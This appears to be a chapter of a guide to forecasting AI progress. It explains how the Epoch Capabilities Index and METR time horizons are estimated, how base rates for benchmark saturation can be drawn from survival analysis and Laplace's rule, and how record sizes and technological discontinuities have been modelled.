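If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, its scores put W at −1.0, X at 2.0 and Y at 2.9. X's and Y's scores on the hard benchmark are 1 unit apart on the logit scale, which is about the gap between their capabilities, so that benchmark's slope is also about 1. Y scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its difficulty equals Y's capability, 2.9. Z scored 88% on it, which puts Z at about 4.9. Z is therefore nearly 6 units above W, even though the two models were never tested on the same benchmark.

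The link between two benchmarks depends on the accuracy of the scores used to make it. If Y had scored 97% on the easy benchmark instead of 95%, the same arithmetic would put Z about 7.4 units above W. A change of prompt could easily cause a difference of two percentage points, which near the ceiling would stretch the whole scale. The method therefore needs many overlapping models, preferably with scores well away from the floor and ceiling.

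### What Ho and colleagues found

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They fit all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

The scores alone don't determine the scale, because the predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty is shifted by the same amount, or if they are all doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65.

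The program used no release dates or compute figures, so the method doesn't force capability to rise smoothly over time. The capability of the best models still rose in a fairly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. The rankings also matched what users of the models would expect. The formula explained, on average, 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25.

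The formula's errors have a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. A separate analysis of much the same data found a second dimension, roughly being good at coding and poor at vision and mathematics. A single number leaves this out, a limitation Ho and colleagues accept to keep the method simple. They also warn that the formula probably overstates how hard the newest benchmarks are, because most models so far have scored close to zero on them, where the curve is flat.

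They also used the series in two other ways, first to estimate how fast training methods improve. They found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the estimate rests on three families of Llama models (Meta's open models), and the uncertainty range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

The second was to test whether the series could give early warning of an acceleration. In simulated data where progress suddenly doubled in speed, the method usually detected the change within two to three months. It also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so a forecaster should treat such a signal as a reason to look at other evidence.

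### Why old index values change

Epoch AI publishes the index on a more convenient scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models are 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, so one of those units equals roughly 24 index points, and GPT-4 would be at about 125 on the index.

Only the two anchor models keep the same index values when new data arrive. Scores from a new benchmark can change the estimated slope of an old one on which the same models were tested, which in turn changes the estimated capability of every other model tested on the old benchmark. Suppose a later model is 0.42 units above GPT-5, which gives it an index value of 160. If a new fit narrows the gap between the anchors from 0.84 to 0.80 units and changes nothing else, the later model's value rises to 160.5. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that the choice of anchors may also change one day.

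Epoch AI has also switched to fitting the index with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single estimate. It publishes the average and a 90% interval. The interval shows the uncertainty in a model's position relative to the anchors, which are fixed by definition and so have no uncertainty. Each model still needs at least four scores, but only scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for guessing and maximum score, now count.

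Anyone who writes a question about the index has to allow for all this. The question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* on the prediction-market site Manifold resolves on the scores that Epoch AI reports at the end of the year, even if Epoch has rescaled them. If the meaning of the scores has changed, the person resolving the question may adjust them to match the old scale, so forecasters are partly predicting that person's judgement.

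### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. METR relies on estimates for the 29% of tasks that have no usable times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that these people know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

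Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a curve for the probability of success:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' scores, but METR measures it by timing people, which is why METR can report its results in hours.

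The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%, or h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, roughly the values for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. With β = 1 it would be 3 hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ quite a bit in reliability.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Horizons are measured by how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster, so a horizon doesn't show how long a model can run on its own.

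Forecasters who care about dependable automation would prefer a 99% horizon. METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limits that estimating one would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) shows how much the results depend on the tasks. METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and dropping 15, and it revised another 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had human completion times for only five of them. It then remeasured 14 models. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. Almost all the new estimates were within the old margins of error. But because the estimates fell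 for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

### Where the long tasks run out

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally because the model had nearly saturated the tasks. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so few results show where the model's success rate drops.

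With so little data on long tasks, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The failures had made the curve shallower, so it dropped to 50% at a longer task length. A related mistake affected METR's published figures until March 2026. The software penalised steep curves, and removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

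| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

Most of the difference in the private-task figure comes from a few RE-Bench tasks, and METR suspects that it mainly reflects how much a handful of tasks can move the result. The difference also raises the suspicion that the model had trained on the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not.

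The adjustment for human times is the least certain of these. METR estimates that one person's time is usually within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that an estimate made without timing anyone is usually within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest therefore probably include many whose length METR has overstated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. All the figures are inside Cotra's interval, though the lowest is barely inside it.

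In May 2026 METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published no further horizons on those tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.), uses a new task set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a press report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now manage tasks that take a person about a work week.

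A forecaster shouldn't simply add these values to the end of the old series. The January revision changed GPT-5's value by 55%, even though about two-thirds of the tasks came from the old set, some of them in revised form. Part of any jump between the old series and the new one may therefore come from the change in tasks. Comparing the values for models measured on both sets would show how much.

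### Is there a good y-axis?

The ECI and time horizons show largely the same trend on different scales. The ECI climbs in a nearly straight line, while time horizons in hours curve sharply upwards. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability on their scale explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) confirms that the two measures stayed closely correlated until METR's tasks ran out.

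Sceptics argued in 2026 that neither axis is right, because AI capability has no good y-axis. Claiming that progress has accelerated requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal changes, as they do in degrees Celsius. If METR's hours measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12) would be larger than all the progress in AI before it, which few people would accept. The ECI avoids this result, and Epoch AI thinks a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

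The sceptics reply that the equal steps come from the assumed curve. On the logit scale, going from 50% to 88% counts for twice as much as going from 27% to 50%. METR also tried the Cauchy curve, which has thicker tails and makes the first step count for almost three times as much as the second. Benchmark scores don't clearly fit one curve better than another. The ECI also relies on the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. If each benchmark can have its own curve, the scores show only which models are better, not by how much.

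Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a clear case of this in METR's data. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI models depends on the time it takes humans, instead of assuming that each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their statistical model predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard one on all twelve of their measures.

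Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them to human time. After rescaling, these abilities nearly matched METR's published horizons, more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be closer to an ability index like the ECI than its labels in hours suggest. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential rise, because the fit doesn't use release dates.

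The sceptics also point out that benchmark designers choose tasks that separate current models, so the tests change along with the models they measure. The ECI and the time horizon both began rising faster in 2024, but their agreement may not be independent confirmation, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in the same year as a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as the older ones.

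METR's tasks also combine two kinds of work. The shortest tasks are single software actions, and most of the longer ones require many steps in a row. If one model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 98%, they are 3 points apart on a single step, but their success rates on a 20-step task are 36% and 67%. Even on the logit scale, the gap grows from 0.9 to 1.3. If models moved from short tasks to long ones in 2024, steady improvement in each step could have looked like an acceleration.

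This explanation fits the data but is hard to test, because the new models and the new tests arrived together. Real acceleration could also explain the steeper slopes. Epoch AI found the 2024 change in several measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch acknowledges that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. Its finding therefore doesn't rule out an artefact shared by those measures.

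### What a forecaster can still use

The best reply to the sceptics is that many forecasts don't need each point on the index to represent the same amount of progress. Rescaling the index doesn't change the date at which each level was first reached, as long as the models stay in the same order. If one developer reaches an index value of 140 in January and another reaches it in July, the second is six months behind on any such scale. A forecaster can therefore measure gaps in months and ask how long followers usually take to catch up. The choice of scale does matter for judging whether progress was twice as fast this year as last.

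The ranking is less certain among the leading models. Ho and colleagues' top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress at the measured pace. A change in the mix of benchmarks could reorder several of them, especially if it favoured coding over vision.

Errors in the human completion times affect the estimated time horizons much more than their doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. It could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler lacked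 the data to check.

A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings. At 131 days each, that moves the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months. This error is large for a question about next year but modest for one about the next decade, provided the doubling time holds.

A question about a published index value is easier still. The forecaster only has to predict what Epoch AI will report, so the number's past behaviour is relevant even if its steps have no deeper meaning. Forecasters can also turn an index forecast into a benchmark forecast. If they expect the best model to go from 145 to 150, the fitted curves imply a rise from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 49% to 59% on WeirdML. Ho and colleagues suggest this especially for benchmarks with few results so far. They add that extrapolating a benchmark's own scores may be better if the benchmark depends heavily on skills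 that a single capability number misses.

The hardest questions are about values far above any yet measured, such as a horizon of several months. METR's tasks are self-contained, but most human projects of that length involve working with other people. METR would have to decide whether to include collaborative work, and different reasonable choices could produce quite different trends. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty might rise unusually slowly or steeply with length among longer tasks, as it did among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

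## Base rates from counting past benchmarks and records

A newly released benchmark has only one or two scores, so a forecaster has no trend to extend. The forecaster can still look at how long after release models reached some fixed score on earlier benchmarks. Each earlier benchmark then counts as one case, however many records models set on it.

### A table of passing dates

The table below uses 80% as the fixed level, as does *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025), a survey of reasoning benchmarks. The table gives the months from each benchmark's release to the date by which a model had passed 80%, or to the last comparable score if no model had.

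| Benchmark | Released | Early score | Last comparable score | Months | Passed 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | 55% (before o3) | 80.9%, Dec 2025 | 16 | Yes |
| Cybench | Aug 2024 | 35% | 82%, Dec 2025 | 16 | Yes |
| FrontierMath | Nov 2024 | 2% | 97.6%, Sept 2026 (corrected version, Tier 4) | 22 | Yes |
| OSWorld | Apr 2024 | 12% | 72.6%, Dec 2025 | 20 | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | under 10% | 65.0%, Sept 2026 | 20 | No |
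| ARC-AGI-3 | Mar 2026 | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) | 62.7%, Sept 2026 | 6 | No |
| FrontierMath Erdős | late 2026 | 3% | 3% (first results) | 0 | No |

Most of the 2024 and 2025 scores come from the AI Digest survey, and OSWorld's starting score of about 12% comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Its latest score, by Claude Fable 5.1, comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a new model, which includes rivals' results. The newest benchmark consists of 68 unsolved mathematical problems. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other models scored 0%.

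The passing dates are the latest possible dates, because the survey gives scores only for the end of each year. A model may have passed 80% on Cybench months before December 2025.

The FrontierMath row combines scores from two different tests. The best score on the first version rose from 2.0% at release to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) describes 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of that version, so the later score is 118 correct answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on the corrected version of Tier 4, a separate set of exceptionally difficult problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems in that set, two of them public, so the score is 40 of the 41 private problems.

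The difference between 40.7 and 97.6 doesn't measure nine months of progress. The row can still be used to date when a model passed 80%, assuming that a model that solves nearly all the hardest problems would also solve 80% of the easier ones. The true date is probably earlier than September, since OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Fable 5 also scored above 80% on the corrected Tier 4.

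The corrections also made it possible for a model to pass the benchmark. By Epoch AI's count of faulty problems, the highest possible score on the first version was about 57%, so the benchmark would have stayed in the "no" rows however good models became.

OSWorld needs the same check. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the same as the top score on the original OSWorld at the end of 2025. The match is a coincidence, and the newer score doesn't show when a model passed 80% on the older test.

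ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that Willison's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates to March 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score on it depends on the set-up. OpenAI reports 99.9% after changing two settings to match real-world use more closely. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the organisers' standard software, and the table uses this result.

### Benchmarks that have not passed yet

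Models have passed three of the seven benchmarks, two of them within 16 months. Counting only those three suggests a 67% chance that models will pass a new benchmark within 16 months. This estimate is too high because it leaves out OSWorld and Humanity's Last Exam, which models had still not passed after 20 months. Dividing the two by all seven gives 29%, which is too low because ARC-AGI-3 has been out for only six months and models might still pass it within 16.

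Averaging the time to pass over only the benchmarks that models have already passed makes recent benchmarks look quicker to pass than they are, because only the quickest recent ones have had time to be passed. Deveci and Ataman compiled 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had used to evaluate their models. Models had scored above 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024.

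Deveci and Ataman conclude that models had already passed nearly all benchmarks released before 2025, but their figures don't support this. Ten of the unpassed benchmarks were released before 2025, so even if all 27 passed benchmarks were too, models would have passed only 27 of 37, or 73%.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method in medical statistics, uses each unpassed case for as long as someone followed it. It gives the probability S(t) that a benchmark is still unpassed t months after release:

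S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n).

The product has one factor for each time up to t at which a benchmark passed. In each factor, d is the number of benchmarks that passed at that time, and n is the number still unpassed and under observation just before then.

The first passes in the table come at 16 months. The count at that point excludes ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Erdős, because nobody has observed them for that long yet. Two of the remaining five benchmarks pass, so S(16) = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The estimated chance that a new benchmark passes 80% within 16 months is 40%.

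FrontierMath is the next benchmark to pass, at 22 months. Observation of OSWorld and Humanity's Last Exam ended at 20 months, so FrontierMath is the only one left, and S(22) = 0.6 × (1 − 1/1) = 0. This zero, which would mean that every benchmark passes within 22 months, rests on a single benchmark. Estimates at the end of a Kaplan–Meier curve are often this fragile.

The 40% is uncertain too. If the five benchmarks were independent cases, a 95% confidence interval for two passes out of five would run from about 5% to 85%. The uncertainty is wider than that, because developers test the same models on several of the benchmarks.

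Other defensible choices would change the result. Accepting OpenAI's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 adds a pass at six months, when six benchmarks were under observation. Then S(16) = (1 − 1/6) × (1 − 2/5) = 0.5, so the chance of passing within 16 months rises to 50%. Lowering the passing score to 50% has a larger effect, because models had passed that score on all six benchmarks with any follow-up, the slowest within 22 months.

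The method also assumes that benchmarks which leave the count early would have passed at the same rate as the ones that stay. This may not hold, because according to Deveci and Ataman, a company tends to report a benchmark less often or drop it once its models score highly on it. OSWorld leaves the table at 72.6%, close to the level. If benchmarks often leave when they are nearly passed, the method will underestimate how quickly benchmarks pass.

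Robotics has a second set of cases with better dates. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the best robot-control program can expect to succeed at least half the time on 90% of the tasks. One set of tasks was saturated at release. Others took 7, 16 and 21 months, and a fifth took at most 12. The sixth, RoboDojo, was still unsaturated after four months. The estimates are:

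| Months since release | Under observation | Newly saturated | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 21 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The chance of saturation by 16 months is 79%, about twice the chance of passing 80% in the other table. Part of the gap may come from how saturation is defined, since a program can meet the robotics standard while failing nearly half its attempts.

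A forecaster can also use the curve to account for time already elapsed. RoboDojo had gone four months without saturating, so its chance of saturating by month 12 is 1 − 0.42/0.83, or about 50%. In those four months, the share of its tasks on which the best program's expected success rate was at least 50% had risen from 11% to 44%, so someone taking the inside view might give a higher estimate.

### Events with few or no precedents

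A plain frequency gives 0% for anything that has never happened and 100% for anything that has always happened. Neither is believable after only a few cases. Laplace's rule of succession replaces the frequency s/n, for s occurrences in n cases, with

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary occurrence and one imaginary non-occurrence to the record. It follows from assuming that the event has the same unknown probability in each case, and that every value of that probability was equally likely before seeing any data.

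The base rate for the AI Digest survey's questions on OpenAI's risk ratings was three out of three, or three out of four counting the withdrawn persuasion category. Laplace's rule changes these to 4/5 (80%) and 4/6 (67%). The adjustment is large with three or four cases but would be very small with a hundred.

The rule can also correct the end of the Kaplan–Meier curve. If we split the 22 months into two stages at month 16, the chance of passing is (2 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 3/7 in the first stage and (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3 in the second. The chance of passing by 22 months is then 1 − (4/7 × 1/3), or 81%, which is more sensible than the curve's 100%. This figure is rough, because splitting the same period into more stages would add more imaginary cases.

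Laplace's rule gives any event a 50% chance when there are no past cases. That is a poor estimate of the chance that models will solve 80% of a set of famous open problems within a year, because the difficulty of the problems is better evidence than the lack of earlier sets to count.

The rule also doesn't specify what to count. Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that an unprecedented AI achievement will happen in the coming year. Counting each year since 1956, when the field got its name, gives 70 failures and a probability of 1/72, or 1.4%. Counting from 2020 gives six failures and a probability of 1/8, or 12.5%. The assumption of a constant probability is hard to defend in either case, because AI systems in 1960 were far less likely to reach most achievements than current systems are.

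### Which benchmarks get counted

These tables include only benchmarks that people kept testing models on, which leaves out many. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) examined 3,765 benchmarks in language and vision, and only 1,935 (51%) had results from three or more different dates. The rest have too few results to give a passing date. Some may have been too hard, but others probably attracted little interest. A base rate from well-documented benchmarks therefore applies to tests that developers work on, and will be too fast for tests they ignore.

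This problem affects even the best-known picture of benchmark progress. In 2021, Kiela and colleagues introduced Dynabench, a platform on which people write new test questions to fool current models. Their paper included a plot that put several famous benchmarks on one scale:

normalised score = (score − human score) / (human score − first score).

The plot scales each benchmark so that the first result is −1 and human performance is 0. Models took well over a decade to match human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from the 1990s, but only about a year on GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tests. The plot makes it easy to see that models have been beating newer benchmarks sooner. But the benchmarks were famous and models had already beaten most of them, so the plot can't show how often a new benchmark goes unbeaten for a long time. Human performance is also not the same as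 a score of 80%, and on some tests it is lower.

Akhtar and colleagues found only weak evidence that attention speeds up saturation. From the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports by large developers, they kept those that appeared in at least five reports, then added highly cited benchmarks and some others to fill gaps, for a total of 60. The more cited benchmarks were more saturated, but after allowing for age the association was weak and not statistically significant. The number of developer reports that used a benchmark made almost no difference to how saturated it was.

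This is weaker evidence against the selection problem than it looks, because it compares popular benchmarks with very popular ones and leaves out those that nobody worked on. Selection may also explain why saturation rose so little with age in their data. Developers have little reason to keep using an old benchmark once it stops separating their models, so the old ones still in their reports may be unusually slow to saturate.

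Benchmarks with larger test sets or expert-written questions tended to be less saturated, though these comparisons are partly confounded by benchmark age. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. Choosing a reference class means deciding how closely the counted benchmarks must resemble the one in the forecasting question.

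### How large the next record will be

The date when AI reaches a given level on a benchmark leaves out the progress made before then. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, used past records to predict how much the next record will improve on the last. No benchmark in their data had more than 14 records, so they began with speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a computer game as fast as possible. This gave them 1,731 records in 25 categories.

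In speedrunning, improvements shrink as records accumulate, and they follow a power law: the typical size of an improvement is proportional to the number of earlier records raised to a fixed negative power. Erdil and Sevilla then fitted a similar formula to machine-learning results from Papers with Code, up to November 2021. If g is the t-th improvement in a benchmark's error rate, measured on the logit scale, then

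ln g = α + β ln t + ε,

where α sets the size of a benchmark's first improvement, β sets how fast improvements shrink, and ε is random variation. The average α was −1.545 and β was −0.573, so the typical improvement is about 0.213 × t^(−0.573). For a benchmark on which the best model scores 50%, that means a next record of about 55% if it is the first improvement and about 51.4% if it is the tenth.

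Three improvements are too few to estimate a benchmark's α reliably. Erdil and Sevilla assumed that the α of each benchmark comes from a common bell curve and fitted all the benchmarks together, which pulls the estimate for a short series towards the average. With their figures for the variation between benchmarks (0.203) and within them (1.16), the estimate for a benchmark with k improvements keeps a fraction 0.203k / (0.203k + 1.16) of that benchmark's own difference from the average. The fraction is about a third for three improvements and two-thirds for twelve. The publisher's corrected sales estimate likewise weighted the individual case by how informative it was.

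To test the formula, the researchers hid the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted it. The average absolute error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement. An alternative formula with exponential decay did almost as well, at 10.8%, and the data were too noisy to tell which was better.

The gain over the baseline overstates what a forecaster would get in practice, because the hidden improvements had all happened and a forecast of no change was certain to be wrong. The answer to a real question with a deadline also depends on whether a record is set in time. Erdil and Sevilla modelled this timing only for speedrunning, where their combined forecasts eight weeks ahead had an error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for a forecast of no change.

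If each attempt at a record were a random draw from an unchanging distribution, the gaps between records would grow exponentially. Beating a result in the top 10% would take ten attempts on average, and beating the next record would take about twenty. In both speedrunning and machine learning, the gaps were roughly constant or grew slowly, so the attempts must have become better or more frequent.

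When β is above −1, the improvements shrink so slowly that their sum has no limit, and the predicted error rate goes to zero. Erdil and Sevilla took this as a sign that machine-learning benchmarks were still far from their best possible scores. They expected the pattern to break as models approached the lowest error rate any system could achieve. Models would reach that point early on a benchmark with many faulty problems.

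The random variation is large enough to allow sudden jumps. About one in 50 improvements should be ten times the recent size, and about 2% of the formula's errors were larger than a factor of 7.4.

The o3 result on FrontierMath is a good check because it came three years after the data ended. Going from 2% to 24% is a gain of 2.7 on the logit scale, about 13 times the typical first improvement. With both kinds of variation included, the formula puts the chance of a jump at least that large at about 1.4%. Using Epoch AI's lower figure of 18.7% for o3 raises that chance to 1.9%. The jump was rare but consistent with the formula, especially since people single out FrontierMath partly because of it. Across dozens of new benchmarks, one or two such first improvements would be unsurprising.

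### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps over a much longer history. The researchers gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, many of them from the public (AI Impacts, 2019). They completed 21 case studies, covering 38 trends such as bridge length, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the power of explosives.

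They measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

jump = (new value − last value) / past yearly rate − years since the last value.

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value plainly departed from it.

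Of the 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events. Nuclear weapons produced a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable produced one of about 2,000 years in message speed. Chess programs had no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that began the deep-learning boom, did not produce one in image recognition in 2012 either, although it could be compared with only two earlier years of competition results.

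Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain such jumps, so they treat the frequencies they found as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

The size of a jump depends on the curve drawn through the earlier data. The researchers found eleven moderate jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest sailing warships when they assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when they assumed hyperbolic growth, which steepens faster than exponential growth.

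A forecaster applying these frequencies to AI has to choose between a rate per year and a rate per data point. On average, a trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, and 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. For a benchmark with ten new records in two years, the yearly rate implies a 0.2% chance of at least one such jump, and the rate per data point implies about 13%. The rate per data point is probably closer for AI, because the yearly rate comes partly from centuries in which little happened, but it is still affected by the bias towards jumpy trends.

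The hundred-year threshold also works poorly for benchmarks. If a benchmark lasts two years, a jump can equal a hundred years of earlier progress only if scores had hardly moved before it. FrontierMath was a month old when o3 arrived, so there was no past rate of progress to compare the jump with.

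## Extrapolating a trend and choosing its shape

Once a benchmark or index has several dated records, a forecaster can extend its own trend instead of relying on how other benchmarks behaved. The forecaster chooses a scale for the scores, a start date for the series and a type of curve, then fits the curve to the records and reads off its value on the date in the question. To set a range around that value, the forecaster repeats the process using only earlier records and measures the errors in predicting the later ones. Fitting the curve takes a few lines of code, but choosing the scale, start date and type of curve is harder and can change the answer by more than a year's worth of progress.

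### Why percentages mislead

Suppose the record on a benchmark rises from 2% to 4%. In percentage points this equals a rise from 10% to 12%, but the first model answers twice as many questions as its predecessor and the second only a fifth more. The logit scale reflects this:

| Rise | Points gained | Gain on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |

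The rise from 2% to 4% is therefore much closer to a rise from 10% to 20%. In both cases the odds of a correct answer roughly double, from 1:49 to 1:24 and from 1:9 to 1:4.

A straight line in percentage points tends to be too flat while scores are low and too steep as they approach the maximum. On GPQA Diamond, a straight line through the GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro scores gives 98.6% for February 2026. A line through the same two scores on the logit scale gives 94.2%, which is closer to the actual record of 95.45%.

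The logit scale magnifies noise in very low scores. On a benchmark with 50 questions, going from 2% to 4% takes one more correct answer, which could easily be luck, but on the logit scale that gain is more than three times as large as going from 10% to 12%. A forecaster should also adjust the scores for guessing and for faulty questions before converting them.

### Steinhardt's forecast of MATH

In July 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, published a forecast of the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems for high school students, as of 30 June 2023. Google's Minerva model had just raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. Steinhardt calculated the average gain since the benchmark came out as 2.9 points a month. Extended for another year, that gives

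50.3 + 12 × 2.9 = 85.1%.

He thought this was too high because other benchmarks had usually slowed down after a large early gain. He saw this in the Dynabench plot of famous benchmarks and on another benchmark, where the record rose from 67% to 86% within two months but took four more months to pass 90%. He guessed that MATH would progress at 60% of its earlier pace, which gives 71%.

Steinhardt also took the inside view. He and his research group listed ways to improve on Minerva, such as a larger model and more mathematical training text. They could easily imagine the record rising by more than 14 points, to about 64%. They found a gain of more than 21 points (to about 71%) fairly plausible and did not rule out one of 28 (to about 78%).

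For the low end he used a base rate. He counted six papers since the start of 2019 that had introduced a leading language model, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%. For papers specific to mathematics he guessed 1.1 a year, which gives 33%. If the two were independent, the chance of a year with neither would be 6%, but he expected years without one kind to tend to lack the other, and a new language model might not be tested on MATH. He settled on a 12% chance of no significant progress.

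He combined these estimates by judgement, then raised his forecast a little because the forecasters on Metaculus were more optimistic, with a median of 74% and a quarter of their probability above 83%. The actual result was 69.6%, a record OpenAI set with a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned on mathematics. It fell at the 41st percentile of his final distribution.

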